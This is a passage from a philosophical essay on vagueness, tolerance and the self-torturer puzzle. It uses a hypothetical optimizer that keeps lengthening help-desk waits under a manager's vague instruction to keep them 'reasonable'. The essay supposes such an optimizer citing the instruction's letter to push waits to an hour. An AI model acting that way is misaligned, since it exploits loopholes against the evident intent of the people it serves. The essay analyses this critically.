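1. Using a language is like playing a game, in which rules determine the allowed moves.
2. Competent speakers can discover features of these rules by reflection. They can consider how they would justify using a word, how people learn it, what purpose it serves, and what their own senses and memory can manage.

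Wright argues that the second claim leads to tolerance, for reasons that vary from word to word. People apply "heap" by casual observation, and it would be absurd to count grains to check whether someone had obeyed an order to pour out a heap of sand. A difference too small to notice casually therefore can't affect whether the word applies. People learn "red" from samples and have to remember how the samples looked, so a change of shade too small to remember can't affect whether something counts as red. Calling someone a child affects what we may demand of her, and it would be unfair to base a large difference in duties on a single heartbeat's difference in age.

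A similar argument works for "reasonable". If the manager praised her staff for a 12-minute wait and reprimanded them for a 12.1-minute one, they would think her unfair and might wonder whether she understood the word. On this argument, the purpose of the word rules out a sharp line, so she didn't just forget to draw one.

But the rules for "heap" also require speakers to withhold the word from a pinch of salt, while together with tolerance they require speakers to apply it. Nobody can do both, so speakers can follow the rules only selectively. Yet people use vague words successfully and mostly agree about them. Contradictory rules alone can't explain that agreement, so the rules that reflection reveals can't determine correct use, and the two claims of the governing view can't both be true.

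This is Wright's conclusion, and it is narrower than the claim that vague words are meaningless. He assumes they are useful, since their usefulness is what the governing view fails to explain. He imagines a game with conflicting rules whose players always happen to agree about which rule to invoke. They can cite a rule for every move, but a newcomer who knew all the rules couldn't join in, because he couldn't guess which one his opponent would apply. Wright also compares speakers to public-spirited taxpayers, whose tax system may work well partly because it has loopholes that they refrain from exploiting. He thinks that if we keep the idea of rules of meaning, we have to accept that reflection reveals less about them than the second claim implies.

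One objection is that "reasonable" comes in degrees, so each extra six seconds makes the word slightly less justified and tolerance was never quite right. Wright replies that a speaker must still either apply the word or withhold it. She needs to know when applying it is justified *on balance*, and the arguments from memory, casual observation and fairness apply equally to that question. The optimizer has the same problem, because however finely it grades waits, it must either make the next cut or not. *Probabilistic approaches to vagueness and semantic competency* calls this the relocation problem, in which removing a sharp boundary from one place, such as truth, moves it to another, such as correct assertion.

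### Dummett's argument about observation

Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, reached a more drastic conclusion in the same journal issue. The paradox, which he named after an article by Hao Wang, is that 0 is small, and if n is small then so is n + 1, so every number is small.

He considers several ways out. Giving up mathematical induction doesn't help, because we can still reach any particular number by applying modus ponens enough times. Giving up modus ponens, or the inference from "every" to a single instance, seems to change what "if" and "every" mean. He also considers denying the general premise, and sketches the idea of acceptable "sharpenings" that supervaluationists rely on, but he rejects this too because of words we apply by observation.

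An observational word is one we can apply using our senses alone. If two colour patches look exactly alike, an observational word that fits one must fit the other, since otherwise looking wouldn't be enough to tell whether the word applies. But looking alike is not transitive, because patch 1 can match patch 2, and patch 2 can match patch 3, while patches 1 and 3 visibly differ. A row in which every patch matches its neighbours can therefore run from red to orange, and the rule "same look, same word" requires us to call every patch red.

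Wright argues that such rows are possible wherever we see change as continuous. Suppose matching were transitive, and we could tell apart only finitely many stages of a change. The stages would then fall into bands, where all the stages in a band match each other and none match any stage in the next band. We would see a sudden jump between bands instead of a smooth change.

Dummett concludes that the rules for these words make the general premise correct, that the rules are inconsistent, and that vague expressions can have no coherent logic.

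His argument applies directly to a caller without a clock, who can't feel any difference between 12 minutes and 12.1, so if the first wait "feels reasonable", the second does too. It doesn't apply directly to a manager who reads waiting times from a report. In his later paper *Wang's Paradox* (2007), which has the same title as Dummett's, Wright points out that many vague words aren't observational, including "small" as applied to numbers. But he also shows how the problem can arise for all vague words. Calling a word vague seems to mean that it has no sharp boundary. In classical logic that amounts to tolerance, and even in some weaker logics it leads to a contradiction.

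### Objections to contradictory rules

Some practices have inconsistent rules. Wright mentions that the official rules of croquet are said to have contained a contradiction for years, and that a teacher could teach children division without telling them not to divide by zero. In these cases, however, somebody has stated the rules. Wright (1987), in *Further Reflections on the Sorites Paradox*, argues that an observer who only watched people using "red" would have no reason to suspect a contradiction.

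The objection he considers decisive is that people don't react to the sorites paradox as they do to Russell's paradox. Russell's paradox asks whether the class of all classes that aren't members of themselves is a member of itself. Each answer implies the other, so someone with only an informal idea of a class has no reason to prefer either and has to revise the idea. But people who can't find the mistake in the sorites argument remain certain that the orange patch is orange. If the rules supported both verdicts, we would expect them to have at least some doubt.

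Wright's 2007 paper adds that contradictory rules would cover the whole row, so they should cause confusion everywhere. But people are confident at both ends and hesitate in the middle. Young children also hesitate over borderline cases without having heard of the paradox.

Salles (2015), in *Vagueness: Tolerance and Incoherence*, thinks that tolerance is a rule no competent speaker follows. Anyone who followed it would have to call everybody bald after calling one person bald, and we would say that she didn't know the word. An incoherentist therefore needs a second theory to explain how people actually use "bald", and Salles argues that the contradictory rules add nothing to the explanation. Similarly, if a chess rule both allowed and forbade the knight's usual move, a player couldn't learn from it whether she could make the move.

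Wright could accept much of this, since he used the contradiction to attack the governing view. Salles replies that this doesn't rescue tolerance. If Wright drops only the second claim, the contradictory rules remain. If he also drops the first, there is no longer any reason to believe that tolerance is a rule.

Tolerance also doesn't explain why vague words seem blurred, since a word that applies to every case in the row or to none is precise.

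### Eklund's version

Matti Eklund defends a version of incoherentism on which tolerance is untrue. On his account, competent speakers are disposed to accept both that some small differences never matter and that large enough differences sometimes do. These beliefs are inconsistent when applied to a sorites series, but the contradiction is only between things speakers are inclined to believe, so no pile has to be both a heap and not a heap. In *Incoherentism and the Sorites Paradox*, Eklund contrasts this kind of approach with "reference-based" ones, which start from what the key words stand for.

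The proposal explains why tolerance is so attractive without requiring anyone to obey it. Salles finds it more plausible than the idea that the rules are contradictory, but objects that it makes competence too demanding. Williamson, for example, rejects tolerance and uses vague words well. This objection doesn't seem to defeat the proposal, because people can have a disposition and override it, just as two equal lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

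Another of Salles's examples, from Weatherson, is harder to answer. "Has few children" seems vague, but hardly anyone feels pressure to accept that if an academic with three children has few, so does one with four. Eklund might reply that one child is too big a difference to count as small. But then speakers have no smaller difference to tolerate, so their tolerance can't be what makes the phrase vague. The same problem would arise for "a reasonable number of staff" at the help desk if it had only four people.

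### Judging without a rule

Wright's later papers develop his suggestion that competence with these words doesn't consist in knowing rules. In 1987 he also conceded that some sorites arguments don't depend on rules. A digital tachometer, for example, which displays engine speed, can't register very small changes, but a series of them eventually makes the display jump, at a point that may depend on what it showed before. The sorites argument that the display would never change fails because being unable to detect a difference of a certain size doesn't mean always giving the same answer on both sides of it.

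Wright compares competence with words like "red" to riding a bicycle. A cyclist's skill isn't a learned list of instructions, so there is no list that could contain a contradiction.

In 2007 Wright supports this by comparing "red" with castling in chess. A player can check whether the conditions for castling hold, such as that neither the king nor the rook has moved, and infer that the move is legal. A similar rule for "red" would have to begin "if a thing is such-and-such, call it red", and the only condition that seems to fit every case is being red. Someone could follow that rule only if she already had the concept, and Wright, influenced by Wittgenstein, doubts that people have the concept before they master the word. He concludes that they classify the basic cases without reasons. Someone who calls only one of two matching patches red has no principle for doing so, but she hasn't broken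 a rule and can still be fully competent.

Wright can therefore reject tolerance because it conflicts with the clear cases. He doesn't infer from this that there is a sharp cut-off, since he shares the intuitionists' doubts about the logic that inference requires.

The account fits "red" better than "reasonable", because the manager can give reasons for objecting to a wait, such as callers hanging up or complaining. But these reasons are unlikely to distinguish 12 minutes from 12.1, so if she has to judge those two waits differently, she will be judging without reasons, as Wright describes.

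### Whether the manager intended the permission

Suppose tolerance is a rule for using "reasonable". Since a 2-minute wait is reasonable, the rule makes every longer wait up to 62 minutes reasonable too. Since a 62-minute wait is unreasonable, it also makes every shorter wait down to 2 minutes unreasonable. The instruction therefore both permits and forbids each of the 601 possible waits.

An agent that gives consistent verdicts and gets the clear cases right needs to break the tolerance rule only once. It can obey the rule at the other 599 steps, but the rules don't determine which step should be the exception. Like Wright's taxpayer, a considerate assistant might stop at 8 minutes. An optimizer that maximizes only savings would make the exception as late as possible and stop at 29.9, or ignore the clear cases and go on to 62. Each could cite the instruction to justify its choice.

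There is some reason to think the manager intended this permission. She chose a vague word, perhaps because she didn't want decisions to depend on seconds. If asked whether six more seconds mattered, she would have said no.

The manager's reaction to the result is evidence against this view. Suppose a shopkeeper has told her staff to refund anything returned within 30 days and never to refund opened goods. When a customer returns an opened box after a week, she can see that she gave both orders and has to change one. But a manager who is shown the 600-step argument for an hour's wait will think she has been tricked, not that she half ordered the wait. If she had intended the permission and the prohibition equally, she would be torn between them. This is Wright's objection to Dummett, applied to an instruction. Her reaction is much weaker evidence about borderline waits, such as 20 minutes,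 where she may well be unsure what she meant.

A weaker intention explains both facts. She may have intended that nobody treat six seconds *by itself* as a reason to object, which is compatible with objecting to a wait because it is too long. Agustín Rayo makes a similar distinction about language, which *Probabilistic approaches to vagueness and semantic competency* quotes with approval. He holds that tolerance is a feature of our ability to use words and does not determine which assertions are correct.

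The same paper proposes treating rules of meaning as reasons that speakers weigh. It draws on Charles Travis, who describes two chains of reasons that start at opposite ends of a sorites series and weaken along it. At the help desk, each wait's resemblance to the one before is a reason to approve it, and its resemblance to the one after is a reason to refuse it. At 6 minutes the first chain is much stronger, and at 28 minutes the second is. In the middle, the agent may find that neither is clearly stronger. Reasons can conflict without contradiction, whereas a rule that settled every step would produce one.

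In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane treats vagueness as indecision about where to draw lines and attributes the appeal of tolerance to practical constraints on plans. If the manager is undecided about 12 minutes and 12.1, she hasn't yet permitted either.

So the permission to ignore small changes seems to come from how people reach verdicts rather than from what the manager wanted, unless somebody writes it down. Suppose her written policy classes waits of up to 5 minutes as reasonable and waits of 30 minutes or more as unreasonable, and adds that a change of six seconds or less never alters a wait's classification. Like the old croquet rules, this policy is inconsistent, because applying the last clause 250 times to a 5-minute wait makes a 30-minute wait reasonable. An optimizer that reaches 30 minutes this way has followed that clause exactly, and she needs to delete it.

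## Is one step at fault, or choosing one step at a time?

Deleting that clause does not settle what went wrong at a help desk where the wait has already grown to an hour. The manager could blame one or more of the cuts, or she could say that each cut was sensible when the optimizer made it and that the mistake was judging them one at a time. Philosophers have mostly argued about this using an example in which one person both does the optimizing and suffers the result, so a misunderstood instruction can't explain the outcome.

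### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one, and each turn earns him $10,000. He can never turn it down. Before each decision he may try any of the settings, so he knows what the higher ones feel like.

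Quinn assumes that the man can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, although he can between settings that are far enough apart. One more turn therefore always seems to bring him $10,000 with no added pain. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and would give it all back to have the device switched off. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that this is plausible even if the pain isn't extreme at any one moment, because it lasts for the rest of his life.

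His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000. In standard decision theory, every option has a number, its utility, and the rational choice is the option with the highest one. Numbers can't rise at each of a thousand steps and end lower than they began, so the theory implies that the man is irrational. Yet most people would share each of his preferences. They care more about the money than about a difference they can't feel, and they wouldn't accept a lifetime of agony for any amount of money.

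Nearly everyone agrees that he should turn the dial a few times and then stop, but they disagree about why going to the end is a mistake.

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a variant in which the self-torturer has amnesia. At each stage he has forgotten the earlier turns, thinks an accidental injury causes his pain, and expects no further offers. If he ends up in agony, he seems unlucky, whereas the original self-torturer seems foolish. Yet both men faced the same choices, so if a particular turn was a bad bargain, both of them made it. This suggests that the original self-torturer's foolishness lies in how he handled the series rather than in any single turn.

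Tenenbaum and Raffman turn this into a condition on any solution, which they call Non-Segmentation. In a series, the self-torturer must stop before the last setting, but in any isolated choice between two neighbouring settings he must, or at least may, take the money. They give the example of Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the self-torturer's at some middling setting. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen his pain undetectably, and it would be odd to call him irrational for accepting. White imposes the same condition and thinks that anyone who rejects it is denying that there is a puzzle.

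### Keeping to a plan

Quinn argues that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Suppose he chooses 300. When he gets there he will prefer 301, but he knew that when he made the plan, so he has learned nothing that would justify changing it. Quinn holds that a reasonable strategy still binds a person who correctly foresaw all the facts, including his later preferences, when he adopted it. Quinn accepts that this makes rationality a little like duty, since a past decision can require an act that serves a person's present preferences less well than another act would.

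Michael Bratman argues that a plan binds a person who can expect to regret abandoning it, and that a self-torturer who passes his planned stopping point can expect to continue to the highest setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why he should expect that. If he planned to stop at setting 25, he could go on to 26 and stop there, $100,000 richer in their version of the story and with no noticeable increase in pain. A rational person has every reason to think he will stop before the highest setting, because it is plainly unacceptable.

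White thinks this objection only shows what a defender of plans still has to supply, and he raises a different one. Suppose a self-torturer never makes a plan, assumes he'll stop before the pain gets too bad, and ends up at 1,000. He has abandoned no intention, but he has surely gone wrong. His mistake can't be that he didn't plan, because someone else who made no plan might happen to stop at a sensible place and avoid the mistake. Planning may be good advice, but failing to keep to a plan can't be all that went wrong.

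The objection also applies to the help desk. The manager said "reasonable" and never set a number, so the optimizer had no planned stopping point to go past.

### Vague projects and the permission to refuse

Tenenbaum and Raffman place the fault in the series as a whole. Their main example is an author writing a book. One Sunday she puts down the newspaper and goes back to work, although she would rather read another article and reading it would not have stopped her from finishing the book. The same is true at almost every other moment, so if she always did what she then preferred, she would never finish.

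On their account, a vague project imposes one requirement and grants some permissions. The author must write enough over the whole period to finish the book. She may also write at a given moment even when another activity would be better, considering that moment alone. The requirement never obliges her to write at a particular moment, because no single moment is her last chance to meet it. By contrast, a man who has to buy milk on his way home and has passed six of the seven shops on his route must stop at the seventh.

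A pattern of behaviour can therefore be irrational even though none of the acts in it is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality. They contrast it with a principle of Paul Weirich's, under which swimming the English Channel is advisable only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time.

The self-torturer has two projects, a life relatively free of pain and a decent amount of money. The first permits him to refuse an offer at some point, even if accepting that offer would be better when considered alone, but the second stops him from refusing them all. He is rational if he achieves both acceptably. Barry's single injection doesn't endanger the first project, so Barry isn't permitted to refuse and should take the money, as Non-Segmentation allows.

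White objects that the permission is too generous. Suppose a nuclear plant near someone's office is leaking radiation, and the authorities advise leaving for a few weeks. She is writing an article at the office but could easily finish it at home. Typing is the kind of act her project needs, but it would be absurd to stay there and type. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that such permissions have limits, and mention that nobody may go on typing while a loved one is in a burning building, but they don't say where the limits are. One obvious limit, White suggests, is that a person should not give up a substantial gain for an act that makes no appreciable difference to any of her projects. Under that rule, the self-torturer should take the money every time.

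The self-torturer at setting 300 has plenty of other chances to stop, just as the author has plenty of other chances to write, so those chances don't seem to distinguish the cases. White's objection seems right, and the account needs a way to connect the whole series with the choice the agent faces.

### Plans that nobody made

White makes that connection by asking the self-torturer to choose as if he had had a plan all along. He may go from one setting to the next only if a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start could have included that step. White borrows a rule from Erik Carlson for what counts as a reasonable plan. If the man's preferences are definite, he should not plan to go beyond the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. Suppose that is 300. He prefers 301 to 300, but he also prefers some earlier setting to 301, so no reasonable plan includes the step to 301.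 Anyone who reaches 1,000 must have taken such a step, even if he never had a plan.

On this diagnosis, the self-torturer's mistake is to compare each setting only with the one before it. He keeps asking whether another $10,000 is worth a tiny increase in pain, when he should also ask whether all the money so far is worth all the pain so far.

People usually consider it a fallacy to let past gains and losses influence a decision about the future. White replies with the example of someone who has promised to bring home milk. If the shop on her way closes early, she needn't go far out of her way. But if she goes to the pub after work and stays until the shop has shut, she ought to walk to the late-night market, even though the walk is no shorter than in the first case. There was nothing wrong with going to the pub, and inconvenience can be a good excuse. But a plan to go to the pub and then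 skip the market because it was inconvenient would have been a plan to break the promise, and she is responsible for the whole sequence.

White limits the rule to cases in which the agent could foresee the choices, knew or should have known that some ways of making them would be unreasonable, and hasn't since been surprised by anything relevant. The rule therefore doesn't require anyone to consult an imaginary plan before deciding whether to make coffee or walk the dog. In a note, he concedes that the rule may not help someone who has already gone too far, because it's unclear whether planning to reach 999 would be any more unreasonable than planning to reach 998. An optimizer that has already pushed waits to 40 minutes may be in the same position.

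### Ending in a worse category than necessary

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, thinks people usually misdescribe the puzzle when they say that a series of rational choices takes the man to an option he likes less than the one he started with. His preferences run in a circle, so for every setting there is another he likes better. For example, he likes 301 better than 300. If he may stop at 300 anyway, then ending with an option he likes less than some alternative can't be the mistake in itself.

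In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) sets out the solution from Andreou's later book, *Choosing Well*. People compare options with each other, but they also sort them into categories such as "good", "okay" and "terrible". The boundaries between the categories are vague, so no single turn takes the self-torturer from a clearly good setting to a merely okay one. But some low settings are clearly good, and 1,000 is clearly terrible. Andreou holds that, barring surprises, a rational person making a series of choices doesn't end up in a lower category than he could have reached.

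Thoma accepts that we should assess the whole series but doubts that we need Andreou's categories. She points to a rule from the theory of tournaments that uses only preferences. Option A "covers" option B if the person prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything he prefers B to. He should never choose a covered option. The self-torturer prefers setting 1,000 to 999 and perhaps to a few other nearby settings, where he is also in torment. He prefers setting 50, with mild pain and half a million dollars, to 1,000 and to all of those nearby settings. So setting 50 covers setting 1,000, and he shouldn't end up at 1,000. Thoma doesn't think preferences are the final standard either, because people can form preferences that misrepresent what they care about, and she suspects that the same doubt undermines the categories.

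Andreou's version is easier to apply to the help desk, because "reasonable" is already a category and the manager hasn't said whether she prefers one wait to another.

### Whether some turn is a bad bargain

Other philosophers keep standard decision theory and deny that every turn is worth taking. In a 1997 argument that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy let the self-torturer try the settings in different orders and describe each one with phrases such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Afterwards he gets a report of how often he used each description at each setting. The lowest and highest settings get different descriptions, so the frequencies must change between some pair of neighbouring settings. He might call one setting slightly painful 96.3% of the time and moderately painful 3.7%, and the next one slightly painful 96% and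 moderately painful 4%.

This is evidence that the second setting hurts a little more on average, even if he can't tell on any one occasion. Since he cares about pain, he should set that small increase against the $10,000. Eventually the money will no longer make up for it. (Collecting the evidence would be hard work. To distinguish 3.7% from 4% with reasonable confidence, he would need roughly 33,000 trials of each setting.)

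Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now. Even if he would describe two settings differently at other times, he may not feel a difference between them now. Quinn wanted increments too small to detect even by indirect comparison, but Tenenbaum and Raffman prove that such increments are impossible. If neighbouring settings always felt alike and also compared alike with every third setting, a chain of neighbours would make setting 1,000 feel like setting 1. Some neighbours must therefore differ in how they compare with a third setting.

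Their main reply concerns smokers. Many people think that a lifetime of smoking isn't worth the disease it causes, but that the next cigarette is always worth smoking. If each cigarette adds a little damage to the lungs, Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution may work. But if each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer, every choice is identical, so smoking one more never stops being worthwhile. Standard theory then allows a person with stable preferences to smoke always or never, but not to smoke a few cigarettes and quit.

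Some invented numbers show how strict this is. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing cancer, and a smoker thinks cancer would be worse than missing the pleasure of 50,000 cigarettes. The expected harm of each cigarette then outweighs the pleasure of five, so he shouldn't smoke even the first. The same reasoning applies to a parent who skips the car seat for one short trip and a driver who speeds once because he is late for a meeting. Tenenbaum and Raffman think we need a very good argument before accepting a theory on which the occasional smoker is irrational.

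A standard theorist could answer that the first few cigarettes really are more enjoyable, or that the occasional smoker is treating a small risk as no risk. The second answer seems true of many people. In any case, the smoker's risks don't build up the way the self-torturer's pain does, so the example is a stronger objection to standard theory in general than to this account of the self-torturer. Tenenbaum and Raffman would prefer one solution for both cases.

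### Graded pain

Chappell argues more directly, in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), that some turns are not worth taking, and that this leaves no puzzle. If a hundred equal increases in pain aren't worth a hundred payments, then the average increase isn't worth the average payment. If every turn has the same net value, every turn is a mistake. If the early turns are worth it, perhaps because the first payments matter most to a poor man, then at least the hundredth is not.

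The argument assumes that pain and money can be added up on one scale. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject that assumption for the self-torturer. They think money can compensate him for pain up to a vague threshold, but no amount can beyond it. Chappell finds such a threshold absurd. Suppose it takes 20 points of pain to reach the borderline cases of "a relatively pain-free life" and 5 more to get through them. A person with this aim might choose a rise from 0 to 19 points over a rise from 19 to 25, only because the last 6 points cross the boundary of an English phrase. Chappell concludes that the vague phrase is just a convenient label for an interest that comes in degrees.

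This is persuasive about pain, since people who would pay to avoid agony would also pay, though less, to avoid a moderate ache. It is harder to believe that all aims work this way, and standard theory doesn't require that they do.

### The shepherd's cairn

Elson defends standard theory even for aims that are vague and have a threshold. He begins with Richard Tuck's 1979 example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones to guide him in the hills, before nightfall. One stone never makes the difference between a heap and something less, and finding a stone takes time and effort. So the shepherd can always reason that he may as well start a little later, and by evening he has no cairn.

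Elson makes the case precise. A shepherd called John gets 200 units of utility ("utils") from a cairn, which takes exactly 15 stones. Each stone takes half an hour to move and costs him 4 utils, because he misses an episode of his favourite television programme. He has ten hours, and once he starts he can't stop until dark. His result depends on when he starts:

| Hours of television first | Stones moved | Utils |
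|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 − 80 = 120 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 − 64 = 136 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 200 − 60 = 140 |
| 3 | 14 | −56 |
| 7.5 | 5 | −20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each half-hour he waits gains him 4 utils, but waiting from 2.5 hours to 3 also loses him a cairn worth 200. If he follows standard theory, he chooses the best option at every moment, so he watches television for two and a half hours and then starts work instead of waiting all day.

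Now suppose it's vague how many stones make a cairn. The shepherd then faces a practical sorites, like the dieter with the chocolates. The claim that waiting is always better is equivalent to the tolerance principle that if n stones make a cairn, then n − 1 stones do too. Elson relies on theories on which this principle fails somewhere. Whether the failing instance is unknowable or indeterminate, the claim that waiting is always better is false, so standard theory doesn't imply that the shepherd must go without his cairn.

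This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't much help the shepherd, who still doesn't know which half-hour does the harm.

In *Do we have Vague Projects?*, Chappell doubts that the shepherd's aim is vague. The shepherd wants a pile that will guide him, and any pile either guides him or is so small that he overlooks it. Chappell allows one possible exception. A child on her first flight might want to be inside a cloud, and care whether it is a *cloud*, not how dense its water droplets are. It may be vague whether her plane was ever fully inside one.

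### A curve that peaks at setting 10

Tenenbaum and Raffman anticipated the comparison with the sorites. They replied in a note that the self-torturer isn't looking for the last bearable pain, and that at each step he is also deciding whether a certain increase in pain is worth the money. Elson agrees that a sensible person would stop long before the pain became unbearable. But the turns themselves form a series, from those clearly worth taking to those clearly not, and the boundary between them can be vague.

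He illustrates this with a precise curve. Money is worth 5 utils per setting, and pain costs about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting:

| Setting | Money | Pain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.6 | 31.4 |
| 15 | 75 | 74.6 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 80 | 99.4 | −19.4 |

The money grows by the same amount each time, while each turn adds a third more pain than the turn before. The tenth turn pays 5 and costs 4.4. The eleventh also pays 5, but it costs 5.9, so the self-torturer should stop at setting 10. If he continues, every turn makes things worse, although he remains better off than he was at the start until setting 15. (The formula gives a pain of 1 when the device is off, which should be 0. Subtracting 1 from the pain at every setting would correct this without moving the peak.)

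Elson chose these functions for convenience. He needs only that the first turns are worth taking, that some later settings are worse than 0, and that the curve has no sudden jump. If the self-torturer's preferences are somewhat vague, the peak becomes a zone of settings. The tolerance principle here is that if a setting doesn't maximize utility, neither does the next one. It fails at the step from 9 to 10 on the precise curve, and somewhere in the zone in the vague version.

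A reviewer objected that hardly anyone finds this principle as compelling as the one about heaps. Elson replies that the principle amounts to the judgement that one more turn is always better. People do find that judgement compelling, he argues, because otherwise the self-torturer wouldn't trouble them. He adds that on a dial with a thousand settings the zone may be wide, and that it is hard to believe any particular setting in it is the peak.

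The curve also shows how binary and comparative aims differ once an agent has gone too far. After three hours of television, John can't finish a cairn, so his binary aim gives him no reason to do anything, and he might as well watch television until dark. The self-torturer at setting 11 has a comparative aim, less pain, which still gives him a reason to stop.

This requires Elson to give up Non-Segmentation. On his curve, the eleventh turn is a bad bargain even as a one-off offer. If Barry's back hurts as much as setting 10 does and he weighs money against pain in the same way, he should refuse an injection that raises the pain by one setting.

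### Steps too small to feel

That verdict is easy to accept if Barry can feel the injection. Elson sets imperceptible steps aside at the beginning of his paper, as he says Tenenbaum and Raffman do, and concedes at the end that they are a problem for any view. Pain is bad because of how it feels. If a turn makes no difference to how the self-torturer feels, it's hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000 for it. But a thousand turns that each make no difference can't add up to agony, unless feeling the same is not transitive, which is the problem Dummett found in rows of matching colour patches. Elson says that nobody has given a full account of the self-torturer, whether or not it relies on the sorites.

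The help desk mostly avoids this difficulty because it can time its calls and takes many of them. If it takes 1,000 a day, it can collect 33,000 observations of a given wait in about a month. The share of callers who hang up could then take the place of Arntzenius and McCarthy's report.

### The help desk under each account

Suppose first that the manager's aim is purely binary, like John's. She values reasonable waits at 1,000 units, each cut saves 1 unit, and the longest reasonable wait is 12 minutes, at step 100. The total is 1,100 at step 100 and 101 at step 101, so a single step causes nearly all the damage, as Elson's account implies. But the total then rises with each further cut, reaching 600 at a wait of 62 minutes. An optimizer with this aim that crossed the line by accident would therefore have reason to keep cutting. The manager would surely not agree that an hour's wait is better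 than one of 12.1 minutes, so this can't be all she wants.

She presumably also prefers shorter waits to longer ones, which is a comparative aim. Suppose each cut saves $20 a day. If she minds every extra six seconds equally, whether the caller has already waited 2 minutes or 40, then all 600 cuts are worth making or none is, as with the identical cigarettes. She will want to stop partway only if she minds later cuts more, perhaps because callers lose patience. Suppose the first cut does 20 cents' worth of harm a day, the second 40 cents' worth, and so on. The hundredth cut then does $20 of harm and breaks even, and the next one loses 20 cents a day.

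Nobody would blame the whole outcome on that 20-cent loss. But the six-hundredth cut loses $100 a day, and by then the desk is about $24,000 a day worse off than at the start. Five hundred of the cuts cost more than they saved, and most of them lost far more than 20 cents. So if the manager has costs like these in mind, many of the individual steps were wrong, not just the series as a whole. The optimizer's check missed the losses because it measured only how much longer the wait had become, not what the extra time cost. I expect most managers have something like these costs in mind, even if they couldn't put figures on them.

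The optimizer doesn't have the figures, though. It has only the word "reasonable" and a list of savings, and it can't tell from those which cuts lose money. The philosophers who blame step-by-step choice therefore describe the optimizer's failure better. It could have known at the start that there would be hundreds of cuts, and that no manager would approve a plan that ended with callers waiting half an hour. Given that, White's rule forbids the cut that raised the wait from 29.9 to 30 minutes, regardless of how the two waits compare.

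Software that is given only the current wait and the next proposal can't apply such a rule. It is like the self-torturer with amnesia, and the fault then lies with whoever chose its inputs.

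## Where an agent with a vague aim should stop

Even an optimizer that considers the whole series has to stop at some particular cut. The advice on where to stop differs between epistemicist and supervaluationist accounts of the line, mainly because philosophers disagree about whether an agent may average over the places where the line could be.

### Stopping somewhere in the zone

Elson thinks the self-torturer should stop in the borderline zone, where it is vague whether another turn is worth taking. For an epistemicist, someone who stops there is acting under ordinary ignorance, because he doesn't know exactly what his preferences are.

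Elson also has an argument for people who think there is no fact to be ignorant of. If the man stops before the zone, he could definitely have done better by going on. If he stops after it, he has definitely gone too far. If he stops inside it, it is indeterminate whether he did as well as he could, which seems better than definitely falling short. No setting in the zone is definitely better than another, so he should just pick one. Elson compares him to Buridan's ass, a donkey choosing between two equally good piles of hay.

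Suppose again that the manager values reasonable waits at 1,000 units and each cut saves 1 unit. Wherever the line between reasonable and unreasonable waits is, the best place to stop is the longest wait that is still reasonable. That could be any wait from 5 to 29.9 minutes, so on Elson's argument the optimizer should pick one of those. Stopping at 4.9 minutes would definitely waste a saving.

Elson allows exceptions for some gambles. Suppose it is indeterminate whether one act gives an agent 100 units or 10, while another definitely gives her 80. She should take the 80, which might still be the best she can get. But we can add a third act that gives 10 if the first gives 100, and 100 if the first gives 10. The 80 is then definitely not the best result, but it still looks like the sensible choice.

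Elson doesn't think this kind of exception applies to the self-torturer. That seems right on his curve, where going one turn past the peak loses less than one unit, but at a help desk with a binary aim, going one step too far loses 1,000.

### A hidden line and a single loss

Suppose the line is equally likely to be at any of the 250 transitions between step 30 and step 280. Each step gains 1, and crossing the line loses L once, no matter how far past it the wait goes. The optimizer gets no signal when it crosses.

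Stopping at step 30 yields 30 for certain. At step n inside the zone, the chance of having crossed the line is (n − 30)/250, so the expected total is

n − L × (n − 30)/250.

Each step in the zone therefore gains 1 and loses L/250 on average. If L is below 250, every step is worth taking. If L is above 250, each step in the zone lowers the expected total, but by step 280 the full loss has been incurred and each later step gains 1 again. The highest expected total is therefore either 30 at step 30 or 600 − L at step 600, never inside the zone. The optimizer should stop at step 30 if L is more than 570 and otherwise continue to step 600.

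| Loss L | Stop at step 30 (5 minutes) | Stop at step 280 (30 minutes) | Stop at step 600 (62 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 80 | 400 |
| 400 | 30 | −120 | 200 |
| 570 | 30 | −290 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 30 | −720 | −400 |

With L = 400, a half-hour wait is the worst of the three results. But by then the optimizer has surely crossed the line, so nothing deters it from cutting further, and 320 more cuts bring the total back up to 200. The answer is also very sensitive to L. Lowering the optimizer's estimate of the loss from 580 to 560 lengthens callers' wait from 5 minutes to over an hour.

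Looking ahead makes matters worse here. With L = 400, an optimizer that considered only the next cut would stop at step 30, because that cut gains 1 and loses 1.6 on average. An optimizer that plans the whole series also counts the savings beyond the zone, so it keeps cutting to reach them. White's rule against plans that no one could reasonably adopt would forbid this, but applying the rule requires knowing that the manager would reject an hour's wait, and the value of L doesn't include that information.

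A large L doesn't always protect callers either. Suppose L is 1,000, and staff whom the optimizer can't replace resign without warning, pushing the wait to 19.4 minutes (step 174). Staying there has an expected total of −402, while going on to 62 minutes has a total of −400. So from step 174 on, an optimizer that would never have chosen to enter the zone should continue through it.

### When the optimizer should stop in between

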